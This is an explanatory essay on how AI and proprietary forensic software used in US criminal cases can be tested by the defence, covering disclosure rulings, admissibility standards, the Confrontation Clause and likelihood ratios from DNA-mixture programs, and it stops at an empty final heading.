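# How AI used by judges and lawyers affects the testing of evidence in court

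## What is adversarial testing, and where does AI enter a court case?

Adversarial testing is a way of checking evidence in court. The opposing side inspects the evidence, questions its source and offers contrary proof, and a neutral judge or jury then decides. Common-law countries such as the United States and England build their trials on this method, on the theory that the person a mistake would hurt has the strongest reason to look for one. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now part of those trials. Police use it to place suspects at crime scenes and to draft reports, judges see computed estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend, and lawyers and some judges consult chatbots. How well adversarial testing works on AI output depends on whether the person it is used against can find its errors and show them to the court.

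A murder prosecution in Summit County, Ohio, illustrates the difficulty. In May 2023 prosecutors gave Javion Rankin, who was under indictment for aggravated murder, a report from Cybercheck, a program that a private company makes for police. The report put Rankin's "cyber profile" near the scene close to the time of the killing. His lawyers asked for the software, its algorithms and the data behind the accuracy figures, so that their own expert could check the result. The trial judge ordered the prosecutors to hand everything over. They answered that they did not have the algorithms and could not get them, and that the defence expert could challenge the evidence well enough without them. The judge then tried to reproduce the report's findings with Google, and barred the report. In *State v. Rankin* (2024), the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed that order because a trial judge may not investigate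 the facts independently. It sent the case back without deciding whether a jury could hear the evidence while the software stayed secret.

### From disclosure to decision

Disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery, is the duty to hand the other side relevant material before trial. US prosecutors also have a constitutional duty, established by the Supreme Court in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), to give the accused any evidence that favours the defence and is material to guilt or punishment. Breaches can take a long time to surface. WYSU (2023), an American public radio station, carried an investigation of Ohio trials in which prosecutors had allegedly withheld police reports and witness statements. Between 2017 and 2021, appeal judges found that four defendants deserved new trials, one of whom had already spent nearly two decades in prison.

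Prosecutors often can't hand over details of how an AI tool works because they don't have them. Demetrius and Demonte Carr, brothers prosecuted for murder in the same Ohio county, asked for much the same material as Rankin. Ohio's disclosure rule covers only items that the state holds or can reasonably get, and the prosecutors had already passed on all they held. Adam Mosher, who created Cybercheck, testified that in another case he had invited defence experts to spend days with him seeing how the algorithms worked. He would not "blindly send" the material, even under a protective order, which lets a party see secret material if they keep it confidential. The trial judge gave the prosecutors 48 hours and then excluded the evidence.

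In *State v. Carr* (2024), the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed that exclusion as too severe. The defence had waited until two weeks before trial to complain to the trial judge, nobody had subpoenaed Mosher, and the judge had not explored a postponement. The appeal judges raised the possibility that a company whose product exists only to help the police acts as an instrument of the state, which would arguably bring its software within the state's duty. They left that question open, and it seems to me the most important one for a defendant in the Carrs' position.

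Admissibility is the judge's decision whether the jury may consider a piece of evidence. The jury then decides how much weight to give it. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs the admissibility of expert evidence. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors judges may consider when assessing a method: whether it can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, its error rate, the standards governing its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it. Most states now use a similar test, while a minority keep the older *Frye* rule, which requires only general acceptance. In *AI Across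 the Criminal Justice System* (2026), the retired judge MacKenzie and the prosecutor David Wallace explain that a 2023 amendment to Rule 702 stressed the offering party's burden of proof because courts had too often left disputes about technical evidence for the jury to weigh.

A judge can ask the *Daubert* questions about AI without understanding its code. But the word "reliable" can mean two things. In *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence*, Grimm, Grossman and Cormack (2021) distinguish validity, meaning how accurately a system does what it was designed to do, from reliability, meaning how consistently it does so in similar circumstances. A program that placed every phone a mile too far east would be consistent but always wrong, so a court needs proof of both validity and reliability.

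Judges sometimes exclude AI output because it fails the admissibility test. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* reports that a New York judge barred Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable. In March 2024, a Washington State judge excluded AI-enhanced video from *State v. Puloka*, a triple-homicide prosecution. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* describes the decision as the first major ruling on such video. Garrett (2025), in *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence*, quotes the judge's worry about "a time-consuming trial within a trial" over a process that no peer could review. Both rulings concerned particular tools, and the text of Rule 702 applies to witnesses. A proposed Rule 707, which the law-firm article *AI Takes the Stand* outlines, would extend Rule 702's standard to AI output that a party offers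 without an expert.

Once a judge admits evidence, the opposing side can challenge it by questioning the other side's witnesses, which is called cross-examination, and by calling its own experts. It has to raise these challenges in time. In *State v. Black* (2024), Adarus Black appealed to the Ohio Court of Appeals against his murder conviction for a drive-by shooting in Akron. Mosher had told the jury that Cybercheck builds a profile of a person from email addresses, social media accounts and similar identifiers, then locates the profile through its attempted connections to open wireless sources whose position is known. He said Black's profile was near the intersection at the time of the shooting.

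Black's lawyers did not challenge the method until the appeal, when the judges could correct only an obvious error that had changed the outcome. The judges assumed, without deciding, that Mosher's testimony was improper, and upheld the conviction on other evidence. Witnesses had seen Black leave a party with the driver of the car and come back with him, and Black had then evaded arrest for about 19 months. But jurors said afterwards, according to Business Insider as quoted in The Week, that they would not have convicted without Mosher and his report. If so, the conviction depended on the machine's conclusion. The judges never ruled on whether that conclusion was sound.

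Finally, judges and juries must decide the case on the evidence in the record. A judge's written reasons let a higher court see what the decision rested on. The Google searches in Rankin's case came to light this way, because the trial judge had put images from them in the order. The searches helped the accused, but the prosecutors had no chance to answer them. An appeal court that accepted them would have had little ground to object when a judge's private research hurt a defendant.

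### Judge-led systems

Much of continental Europe uses inquisitorial systems instead. In Germany, for example, judges lead the inquiry, a written case file grows from the start of the investigation, and the court appoints its own expert, whose results go to both parties. *AI in the Courtroom* (Gless, 2020) compares German and US federal law, using cars that monitor their drivers for drowsiness as the main example. Gless thinks the case file suits machine evidence rather well, because testing an AI tool takes time, repeated runs and a detailed record, and little of that fits into an oral hearing. But German procedure gives the defence fewer ways to challenge the result, while American procedure offers many but has few workable ways to bring records of out-of-court tests into the trial. Gless would combine the two by having both parties scrutinise a shared file. Even a neutral expert's results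 need scrutiny, since the expert may also accept the manufacturer's figures.

### What a challenger needs

In either kind of system, a party who wants to contest a machine's output needs five things.

1. Notice that AI was used. American due process already demands notice and an opportunity to be heard, as Garrett recalls from a Supreme Court decision of 1950. Rankin had notice, because the prosecutors gave him a report that named the program.
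2. Access to the system and its data. This may mean source code, the human-readable instructions from which programmers build software. A working copy to experiment on, or a validation study (a test on cases whose true answers are known), may be more useful. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, someone asked Cybercheck's maker how it could tie a profile to a wireless network, often years after the event. An employee replied that there was "no specific single source of information" for such interactions, which gives an opposing expert nothing to check.
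3. A person who can answer questions about it. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), points out that a witness who merely operates a tool is likely to know little about how its developers made or tested it. The work of exposing a weakness then falls on the defence.
4. The means to investigate: time, money and an expert. Here the relevant principle is equality of arms, the fair-trial rule, prominent in European human rights law, that neither side may be at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case. MacKenzie and Wallace suggest that courts consider appointing experts for defendants who cannot pay for one.
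5. A decision based only on material the parties have seen. A defendant may have everything else on this list and still lose to something the judge looked up in private.

### Four ways in

AI enters a court case as evidence, as a score, as a report or summary of other evidence, or as a private adviser. These four uses put different needs at risk. *United States of America*, a survey by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice with information up to September 2025, includes examples of all of them.

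When a party offers a machine's result to prove a fact, such as a location or a face match, the opponent knows about it but tends to lack access to the system and a witness who understands it, as in the Cybercheck cases. When police use the same tool only for a lead, the defendant may never hear of it, because nobody may mention it in court. MacKenzie and Wallace accept that leads can be useful and reserve the full *Daubert* or *Frye* analysis for evidence at trial. Some judges have recognized the danger of undisclosed leads. The slides *Litigating AI in the CLS* (2024) cite *State v. Arteaga*, in which a New Jersey appeal court in 2023 ordered access to records of the New York police's facial recognition search, including source code, because the technology's reliability bore on the quality of the whole investigation.

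A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Judges see scores from tools such as COMPAS at bail and sentencing hearings, where the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply, so the defendant loses the admissibility check in Rule 702. The defendant often cannot question anyone who built the tool, and may be unable to find out how it works if the company treats that as a trade secret.

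AI also writes about evidence that other people gathered. The Oxford survey lists Draft One, which drafts police reports, and JusticeText, which defence lawyers use to review body-camera footage. A reader may not know that software chose the words, so notice is the first need at risk. Access matters too, but the challenger mostly needs the original recording and the unedited draft, and rarely the source code. The officer who signs a report can answer questions about it, but may be unable to say which details came from memory and which from the program.

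AI is hardest to detect when it acts as a private adviser. A lawyer may ask a research assistant such as CoCounsel for arguments, an expert may ask a chatbot to check an opinion, and a judge may ask one what a word means or whether a witness's story is plausible. The other side normally does not find out. This is mostly tolerable when a lawyer uses AI, because the resulting argument is still tested in open court. An expert can at least be questioned about how they formed the opinion. When a judge uses AI, the parties may not be told, the decision may rest on material they have not seen, and they have no later stage of the trial in which to reply. The Google searches in Rankin's case came to light because the judge disclosed them. If a judge leaves a chatbot's answer out of the written reasons, an appeal court would have no record of it.

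### Are people any easier to test?

Human witnesses are not transparent either. Nobody can inspect an eyewitness's memory or a forensic examiner's sense that two marks match, and an honest witness can be wrong without knowing it. The usual safeguards can also fail for decades. Segura and Smith (2026) reported in *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife's Murder* that a judge had vacated the conviction of Charles McCrory, who went to prison in 1985 partly because of bite-mark analysis. Testers can run a machine through the same test a thousand times, which gives both sides an error rate to argue about, but they cannot do this with an eyewitness. According to MacKenzie and Wallace, trained software has long sorted documents for civil litigation faster and more accurately than human reviewers. On this view, a court that insists on questioning a person may be preferring the worse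 evidence.

That is a strong argument for validated machines. But Grimm and colleagues observed in 2021 that for many AI applications very little was known about the training data or about whether the results were consistently accurate, and neither side can use an error rate that the vendor will not document. Even a good error rate is an average over many cases, so it does not show whether the result is right in the accused's case. In Black's case the police supplied the phone numbers that Mosher analysed, and Black's half-sister testified that he did not have a personal mobile phone. If she was right, a flawless program could still have tracked somebody else. No validation study would have revealed this, so somebody had to ask where the numbers came from.

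## Can an accused person cross-examine a machine?

The Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause gives every defendant in an American criminal trial the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him", which includes the right to cross-examine them. Nearly every court to consider the question has held that a machine is not a witness in this sense. The people who work with the machine can be witnesses, such as the technician who loaded the sample, the analyst who chose the settings, or the expert who explains the result. The clause therefore protects defendants less as software takes over more of the work from people.

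### Absent accusers

The modern law dates from *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), in which the Supreme Court discussed Sir Walter Raleigh's 1603 trial for treason. Lord Cobham, Raleigh's alleged accomplice, had accused him before the Privy Council and in a letter, and both were read to the jury. Raleigh suspected that Cobham would take back the accusation if he had to repeat it in person, and demanded that the judges call him. The judges refused, and the jury convicted Raleigh.

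Before *Crawford*, a judge could let a jury hear an absent witness's statement if it seemed reliable enough. *Crawford* held that the accused has a right to test such a statement by cross-examination, however reliable it seems. The right applies only if prosecutors offer the statement as hearsay, meaning to prove that what the absent person said is true, and the statement is testimonial. Most of the justices treat a statement as testimonial if its main purpose was to provide evidence for a prosecution. A witness's account to detectives of last week's robbery normally qualifies, while a plea for help during the robbery does not. If both conditions hold, prosecutors can generally use the statement only when the person who made it is unavailable and the accused has already had a chance to cross-examine them.

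In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan retraced how the U.S. Supreme Court had applied this rule to crime laboratories. The prosecutors in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) had used signed certificates to prove that a powder was cocaine, without calling the analysts who tested it. The justices held that the certificates were testimonial and refused to exempt "neutral" scientific testing, since analysts can make mistakes or manipulate results. They also rejected the argument that the accused could summon the analysts instead, because the prosecution has to present its own witnesses. The dissenters asked which of the many people involved in a routine drug test would have to appear. That question is harder to answer for a program written by dozens of people.

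*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) dealt more directly with machine evidence. A laboratory analyst had measured a driver's blood alcohol with a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates a sample into its chemical components. He was on unpaid leave by the time of the trial, so prosecutors called a colleague instead. New Mexico's highest court accepted this because it thought the analyst had only copied down the machine's result. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal intact and that he had followed the procedure. His colleague could not answer questions about this or about why the analyst was on leave. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in a concurring opinion that prosecutors had not relied on a machine's printout alone, and she left open whether they could introduce raw machine data alongside an expert's testimony.

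### Why judges exempt machines

Lower courts had already begun to answer that question, and Sotomayor's reservation gave them something to cite. *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* (Welton, 2024) groups their reasons for answering no into three: machines are not witnesses, other rules of evidence deal with machine errors, and nobody can cross-examine a machine.

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that raw data from laboratory machines are not "statements" and that machines are not "declarants", the legal term for people who make out-of-court statements. This follows the hearsay rules, which define a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Moon* (2008), the Seventh Circuit asked how anyone could cross-examine a gas chromatograph. The judges thought the important questions were whether the laboratory had done the work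 properly and what the readings meant, and that an expert could answer both. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit accepted that a machine might malfunction or be tampered with, but treated those concerns as matters of authentication, the requirement that a party show an item to be what the party says it is.

This reasoning is fairly persuasive for a simple instrument, where the most likely mistakes are a mislabelled sample, a poor calibration or a misread chart, and a person is responsible for each. It is much weaker for software that draws a conclusion, because the program makes judgments that an analyst would once have had to defend on the stand. The highest court of the District of Columbia recognized this in *Young v. United States* (2013), calling it too simplistic to treat DNA profiles and a match statistic as merely raw machine data.

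Authentication is also a weak safeguard, because the threshold is low. Welton's example is PopStats, a program that calculates DNA statistics. In 2015 the FBI found an error in it dating from 1999, with implications for thousands of cases. Laboratories had used the program throughout those sixteen years, and a prosecutor could probably have authenticated its results at any point. In 2022 a New Mexico court still rejected a confrontation challenge to PopStats figures because it held that a mathematical calculation cannot be testimonial.

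There is often a person who can be questioned about a machine's report. Angelo Weeden stood trial for assault in Pennsylvania in 2019, and the prosecution used a report from ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire by sound, to show that he had fired twice at a particular place and time. An appeal court held that cross-examination was impossible because a computer had generated the report automatically and no single person was its author. Welton argues that the judges could have ordered disclosure of the system's error rates or let the defence call its programmers. He cites press reports that one Massachusetts police station found ShotSpotter worked less than half the time, and that ShotSpotter employees routinely modified results when police asked. An employee who changes a result can explain why. The Pennsylvania court's better reason for its decision was that the report's main purpose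 was not to provide evidence for a prosecution. The state's Supreme Court upheld the result in 2023, although Justice David Wecht wrote in a concurring opinion that using such a report as proof undermined every interest behind the Confrontation Clause.

### *People v. Wakefield*

New York's highest court has examined the problem most directly, in a case about software that does far more than take a reading. In 2010 somebody strangled a man in his apartment with a guitar amplifier cord. The state police laboratory tested DNA from the cord, the victim's shirt collar and his forearm, but the samples were mixtures from at least two people, and some signals were too faint for analysts to use under the laboratory's rules. The laboratory calculated a match statistic of 1 in 1,088 for the back of the collar. It did not compare the mixture on the cord with the DNA of the defendant, John Wakefield,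 because the mixture was too complex.

Prosecutors sent the electronic data to Cybergenetics, a private company whose program, TrueAllele, also uses the faint signals. The program calculates the probability of each genetic profile that could explain the mixture, then compares the results with the suspect's profile. It reports a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the data are if the suspect contributed than if an unrelated person did. The ratio was 5.88 billion for the cord and 170 quintillion for the back of the collar. In *People v Wakefield*, DiFiore (2022) described these figures as how much more probable it was that Wakefield had contributed, which confuses the probability of the data with the probability that he contributed. If a chief judge can make this mistake, jurors need someone in the courtroom who can explain the number.

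Wakefield argued that TrueAllele had done a laboratory analyst's job, so its source code was the real witness. He said that Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics and developed the program, was only a stand-in, like the colleague in *Bullcoming*. The trial judge asked how anyone would cross-examine a computer program. The defence answered that its experts would read the code and counsel would then question Perlin about what they found. The judge treated this as a request for disclosure and refused it.

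DiFiore, writing for the majority, agreed with Wakefield that the report was testimonial, because Cybergenetics had prepared it at the prosecutors' request for a pending case, but she concluded that the code was not a declarant. Confrontation, she reasoned, means bringing a person face to face with the accused and the jury, who can judge the person's manner of answering, and no one can question code. She also stressed the role of the analyst, who reviews the data and sets parameters, such as the number of people in the mixture, before the program runs. Perlin and the laboratory's analyst had both testified.

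This was a reasonable result in Wakefield's case, since his own expert agreed that his DNA was in the mixtures on the collar and the cord and argued that it might have got there indirectly. As a rule for other software, it depends heavily on whether the developer testifies. Few companies will send the inventor to every trial, and an ordinary operator could describe the settings but not the inferences. Perlin called TrueAllele an "expert system" that makes its own inferences. Judge Jenny Rivera agreed that the conviction should stand because the other evidence was overwhelming, but thought that the program came "pretty close" to replacing human analysts. Even with Perlin testifying, the defence could ask him what the code did but could not independently check his answers. The majority held that Wakefield's lawyers had not properly raised that point.

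The intermediate appeal court had been more open-minded. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2019), it attributed the report to "distributed cognition between technology and humans" and expressly declined to rule out that an artificial intelligence system could be a declarant.

### *Smith v. Arizona* and the substitute expert

Many prosecutors had got round *Bullcoming* by having a substitute analyst offer an "independent opinion" that rested on the absent analyst's findings, instead of reading those findings out. Prosecutors did this in Jason Smith's case. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at an Arizona state laboratory, had tested suspected drugs from a shed where police found him, and had then left her job. Three weeks before trial, prosecutors replaced her with Greggory Longoni, who had not taken part in the testing, and said they expected him to reach the same conclusion. Longoni went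 through Rast's notes item by item for the jury, then gave his opinion that the items were methamphetamine, marijuana and cannabis.

Arizona argued that Rast's notes were not hearsay because the jury had heard them only as an explanation of Longoni's reasoning. Seven justices rejected this. Longoni's opinion had value only if Rast had run the tests she described and got the results she recorded. When an expert passes on an absent analyst's statement that supports the expert's opinion only if it is true, the prosecution is offering the statement for its truth. A substitute may still describe how the laboratory normally works. The substitute may also answer a hypothetical question ("if the test showed this, what would follow?"), provided that prosecutors prove the assumption some other way. Justice Samuel Alito complained that using hypothetical questions would revive a style of testimony that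 courts had abandoned as artificial, and he reprinted one of more than two hundred words from the trial of President Garfield's assassin.

The justices left Arizona's courts to decide whether Rast's notes were testimonial. Notes an analyst makes mainly for quality control or as a personal reminder might not be testimonial. Sharp (2026), in *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams*, calls the holding narrow and finds that it has already raised new confrontation questions.

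Courts have since disagreed, mostly over how an expert may use a machine's data when someone else ran the machine. *Maine Supreme Judicial Court Vacates Conviction Based on Confrontation Clause* (Ankney, 2025) reports that Maine's highest court threw out a drug-trafficking conviction because a toxicologist had testified about tests that other people performed. But Denning's *State v. Tate* describes a June 2025 ruling in which North Carolina appeal judges found no violation where a state expert relied partly on a private laboratory's DNA results.

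Courts in North Carolina and New Jersey treat machine-generated data as separate from testimonial statements. Dixon's *Machine-Generated Data, Lab Tests, and the Confrontation Clause* explains that North Carolina's Supreme Court, in *State v. Lester* (2025), allowed a defendant's phone records because they were purely machine-generated. The UNC School of Government's *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* adds that the court gave a gas chromatograph's analysis of blood as another example. In *State of New Jersey vs. K.W*, the court likewise held that machine-generated data are not testimonial, so a substitute expert may use them to form an independent opinion. The expert in that case broke the requirement of independence by repeatedly reading from the original toxicologist's report, but the defence did not object and itself used the expert's testimony.

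Massachusetts is stricter. In *Commonwealth v. Gordon* (2025), prosecutors accused a woman of passing Suboxone, a controlled medicine, to an inmate. Justice Wendlandt wrote that the only analyst who had tested the substance no longer worked for the laboratory. The court vacated the conviction. Its ruling, as corrected in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Opinion revisions*, applies to an expert's opinion about raw data if that opinion depends on the truth of the absent analyst's testimonial statements. Two justices thought this went too far. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *SJC curtails substitution of forensic expert witnesses* (2025) quotes their view that an expert who independently reviews machine data and testifies to her own conclusions does not violate the Confrontation Clause. A lawyer who filed a brief in the case told New England Law that the court had not addressed opinions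 based on machine data alone. He also worried that prosecutors would lose forensic evidence in many cases because the original analysts would be unavailable.

I think the Massachusetts majority has the better argument, because a chart of peaks shows nothing about the accused until somebody vouches that the right sample went into the machine. The facts in the New Mexico Court of Appeals' *State of New Mexico v. Christopher Eric Gabaldon* (2026) are typical. A week after *Smith*, prosecutors asked the trial judge to let a DNA analyst testify to her own conclusions from raw data, although other technicians had prepared the samples and put them in the machine.

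### When the expert is relaying an AI

None of these rulings concerned AI, but together they suggest how courts would treat an expert who relays a program's conclusion. Under *Smith*, the accused could still object to a testimonial statement by someone who does not testify if prosecutors relied on its truth. They would be relying on its truth if an absent analyst had told the program to assume three contributors, or an absent police officer had supplied the phone number it searched for.

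The program's own conclusion, however, is not hearsay under the reasoning in *Lester*, so an expert could repeat it. If an automated system, rather than Elizabeth Rast, had identified the drugs in Arizona, Longoni might have been free to tell the jury what the system found, although he would have known no more about its work than he knew about hers. Replacing an analyst with software could therefore remove the accused's right to question whoever did the analysis.

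The requirement of an independent opinion may help the accused. An expert can look at a chromatograph's chart and disagree with the analyst who first read it. Nobody can do the same with a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion without running the software again, and an expert who only repeats the figure has no opinion of their own to defend. A judge who enforced New Jersey's condition could exclude such testimony. But the accused would still have trouble challenging the expert's claims about the software's general accuracy. Kagan noted that ordinary scientific studies raise no serious confrontation issue, because their authors did not write them as evidence for a trial. An expert could therefore cite a vendor's published validation study without its authors testifying.

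### Proposals for confronting a machine

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), on which both Welton and Coleman draw, law professor Andrea Roth argues that a machine should be treated as a source of accusations. Designers and operators share responsibility for what a program reports, she argues, but they are not its only source, so calling the programmer the "real" witness leaves part of the accusation untested. She compares the output with the sworn statements that English officials once collected in private, which looked impressive in court but could not be questioned by the accused. She concludes that exempting accusatory machine output altogether seems wrong, at least in theory.

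One objection to applying the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause to machines is that its drafters were thinking of people. A machine takes no oath, intends nothing, and cannot be ashamed of a false accusation. Roth replies that the danger lies in the state's use of solemn-looking allegations that nobody can challenge, and a printout can be as solemn as an affidavit. That seems to me the right account of why the clause exists, but it leaves open what a judge who agreed with her should order.

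Welton assumes that the right exists and asks which kind of access would be useful for each technology. His answer depends on what the machine takes in, how it learned its task, how complex its code is, how much discretion its user has, and whether it changes with age. Programmers wrote PopStats's rules by hand, so disclosing its source code might have exposed the error. ShotSpotter learned to classify sounds from examples, so its error rates would be more useful than its code, which would reveal little. Welton also considers letting the defence test a machine on samples whose true answers are known, and calling operators or programmers to testify.

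*Crawford* is an obstacle to Welton's scheme because the Court there refused to accept proof of reliability in place of cross-examination, and an error rate is proof about reliability. He answers that confrontation was not originally limited to cross-examination, citing Roth and another law professor, David Sklansky. But the Supreme Court's laboratory cases treat live testimony as the proper form of confrontation. Welton accepts that judges may not adopt his scheme, and offers it to legislatures as well.

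Coleman (2026), in *Human Confrontation*, argues that a live witness should still testify. He imagines robots collecting DNA at a murder scene, drones carrying it to an automated laboratory, an AI system declaring a match and a language model writing the report. If the report is testimonial, prosecutors would have to produce a "proximate witness", the person or people closest to the system, or the evidence would be excluded. Judges would consider how involved the proposed witness was in the case, how well they understand the technology, how much of the process they can speak for, and whether they are responsible for it. In Coleman's example, a laboratory analyst with enough time, information and authority to reject the report would review it and then have to defend it in court.

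Coleman's reasons are partly about reliability, since a human witness takes an oath and can explain technical matters to a jury, but mostly about dignity. He argues that someone whose liberty is at stake deserves to have another person make the accusation to their face, even if machines became perfectly accurate. He also thinks exempting software would encourage police to automate simply to avoid cross-examination.

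The proximate witness could become another Longoni, who approves a conclusion without being able to say how anyone reached it. Coleman insists that the review must be real, and says his witness differs from a substitute because no better human witness exists. He points out that courts already accept witnesses with partial memory loss, and that making a witness admit ignorance in front of the jury helps the accused. It may not help much if the jury already trusts the machine. His approach would also have changed nothing for Wakefield, who questioned the program's inventor and still could not check the answers.

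The two schemes work better together, because test results and error rates give the defence something to ask about, and a knowledgeable witness has to answer in front of the jury. Coleman mentions a "human-plus" version that would require both. It would cost more, and prosecutors would sometimes lose accurate evidence because no suitable witness could attend.

Even then, the output would have to be testimonial. Welton thinks a facial recognition search would qualify if police ran it after an arrest to produce evidence for trial. A gunshot alert is harder to classify, because its first purpose may be to send officers to an emergency. Justice Neil Gorsuch has questioned whether purpose should matter at all. In an opinion in *Franklin v. New York* (2025) that Coleman quotes, he wrote that the issue is whether the government uses a witness's statement at trial in place of live testimony. Under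 that test, ShotSpotter's original purpose would not have counted against Weeden, though he would still have had to persuade the court that a machine can be a witness. In the same case, Alito called for the Court to reconsider *Crawford*.

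## When can the defence inspect proprietary forensic software?

A defendant who cannot cross-examine a program can still ask to inspect it. Most American courts have refused when the software is proprietary, meaning that its owner keeps its workings secret for commercial reasons. A few have ordered access on condition of confidentiality. How much a refusal harms the defendant depends on how far the program's result reflects the sample rather than choices its makers and users made.

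### How a DNA mixture becomes a likelihood ratio

A forensic laboratory examines DNA at a fixed set of places on the genome, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. An instrument turns the sample into a chart with a peak for each allele it detects, and a taller peak usually means more DNA. A clean sample from one person has at most two peaks at each locus, so an analyst can compare its chart directly with a suspect's.

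DNA mixtures are much harder to interpret. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey Appellate Division ruling on TrueAllele, describes the difficulties. Two people may share an allele, so one person's peak hides the other's. The copying process creates small "stutter" peaks that can look like alleles. When there is very little DNA, a real allele may fail to appear (drop-out), or a stray fragment may add one that does not belong to the sample (drop-in).

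More than 100 state and federal laboratories interpret such samples with probabilistic genotyping software, according to Primorac, Primorac and Bozhinovski (2026), in *When algorithms testify*. The commonest programs are STRmix and TrueAllele, the program in Wakefield's case. The software weighs each pair of alleles a contributor might have by how well it would explain the peaks, and the result is a likelihood ratio:

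LR = P(E | H1) ÷ P(E | H2)

E is the chart. H1 is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample, and H2 is the hypothesis that an unrelated person did. P(E | H1) is the probability of getting that chart if H1 is true. A ratio above 1 supports H1, and one below 1 supports H2.

Suppose a sample contains DNA from a victim and one other person. At one locus, the victim's alleles are A and B, and the chart has peaks for A, B and C. The other person probably supplied C, plus a second allele that may be hidden under the victim's peaks. The figures in this table are invented.

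| Other person's alleles | Share of population | Probability of the chart | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| B and C | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| C and C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Any other pair | 0.93 | 0.001 | 0.00093 |

The products add up to about 0.022, the probability of the chart if the other person is a random member of the population. If the suspect has A and C, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.022, or about 36. If he has some other pair, the ratio is 0.001 ÷ 0.022, or about 0.045, so the chart is about 22 times more probable if somebody else contributed.

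The program multiplies the ratios from different loci, so ten loci like this one would give a suspect with matching alleles a ratio of about 4 quadrillion. If a second program modelled peak heights differently and put the probabilities in the first two rows at 0.4 and 0.5, the ratio for this locus would fall from 36 to 13, and the ratio for ten loci would fall to about 180 billion. Both results support the same conclusion, but the first ten-locus ratio is more than 20,000 times the second.

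### Two programs and one plastic bag

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) compares the results of STRmix and TrueAllele on DNA from a plastic bag of drugs in a federal drug case. Both programs favoured the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed DNA. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 for that hypothesis, while TrueAllele gave one between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. The prosecutors, whom Thompson had advised, wanted to keep the DNA evidence out. The judge held a *Daubert* hearing but never ruled, because the prosecutors dropped the more serious possession charge and the defendant accepted a plea agreement.

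Thompson compared the results locus by locus and traced the gap to differences in the modelling, in the estimated share of DNA from each person, and in the threshold below which an analyst ignores a peak, as well as to a special rule that TrueAllele applied at some loci. TrueAllele's developer thought the amount of data each program used explained nearly all of the gap. In a commentary on Thompson's article, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023) pointed out that TrueAllele had used 210 peaks and STRmix 24, because the laboratory's threshold for STRmix was 40 units of fluorescence. They then ran STRmix at other thresholds. STRmix's developers did their own runs for *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023).

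| Program | Threshold (units) | People assumed | Who ran it | Ratio in favour of the defendant not having contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix | 40 | 2 | Laboratory in the case | 24 |
| STRmix | 90 | 2 | TrueAllele side | 3.35 |
| STRmix | 20 | 2 | TrueAllele side | 30.5 million |
| STRmix | 10 | 2 | TrueAllele side | 4.8 million |
| STRmix | 25 | 2 | STRmix side | about 125,000 |
| STRmix | 10 | 3 | STRmix side | 4 |
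| TrueAllele | none | 2 | Laboratory of its maker | 1.2 to 16.7 million |

The two companies have a point, since the programs' results are much closer when they get similar data. But the table shows one program's results ranging from 3.35 to 30.5 million for the same bag.

The assumed number of people matters as much as the threshold. At 25 units, STRmix's developers got a ratio for the defendant having contributed of 1 in 125,000 if the mixture came from two people and 1 in 20 if it came from three. When the number is uncertain, one published method takes an average of the two, weighted by how probable each number is given the chart and assuming that the defendant did not contribute:

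LR = LR(2 people) × P(2 people) + LR(3 people) × P(3 people)

The developers saw no sign of a third person, so they expected the result to stay near 1 in 125,000. But the formula is quite sensitive to that judgment, and even a 1% probability of a third person would change the result to about 1 in 2,000.

Thompson recommends that analysts rerun the software with different thresholds to see whether a finding holds up. STRmix's developers strongly disagree. They argue that a laboratory sets its threshold when it validates its instrument, and that lowering it may add real information or only noise. The analyst cannot tell which from the new likelihood ratio, and anyone who runs the program several times may be tempted to report the most convenient answer. The developers compare disagreement between programs to two differing weather forecasts, which are no guide to tomorrow's weather until you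 know each forecaster's record.

These are good reasons for a laboratory to fix its settings in advance, but weaker reasons to deny the defence a rerun, because lawyers ordinarily ask in cross-examination what would follow from a different assumption.

The programs can also disagree about whether the evidence favours the suspect having contributed DNA. STRmix's developers describe *New York v. Hillary*, where the question was whether DNA under a victim's fingernails came from the suspect. STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favour of the suspect having contributed. According to an email from Perlin, TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match, and most of its runs favoured the suspect not having contributed.

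### *People v. Chubbs*

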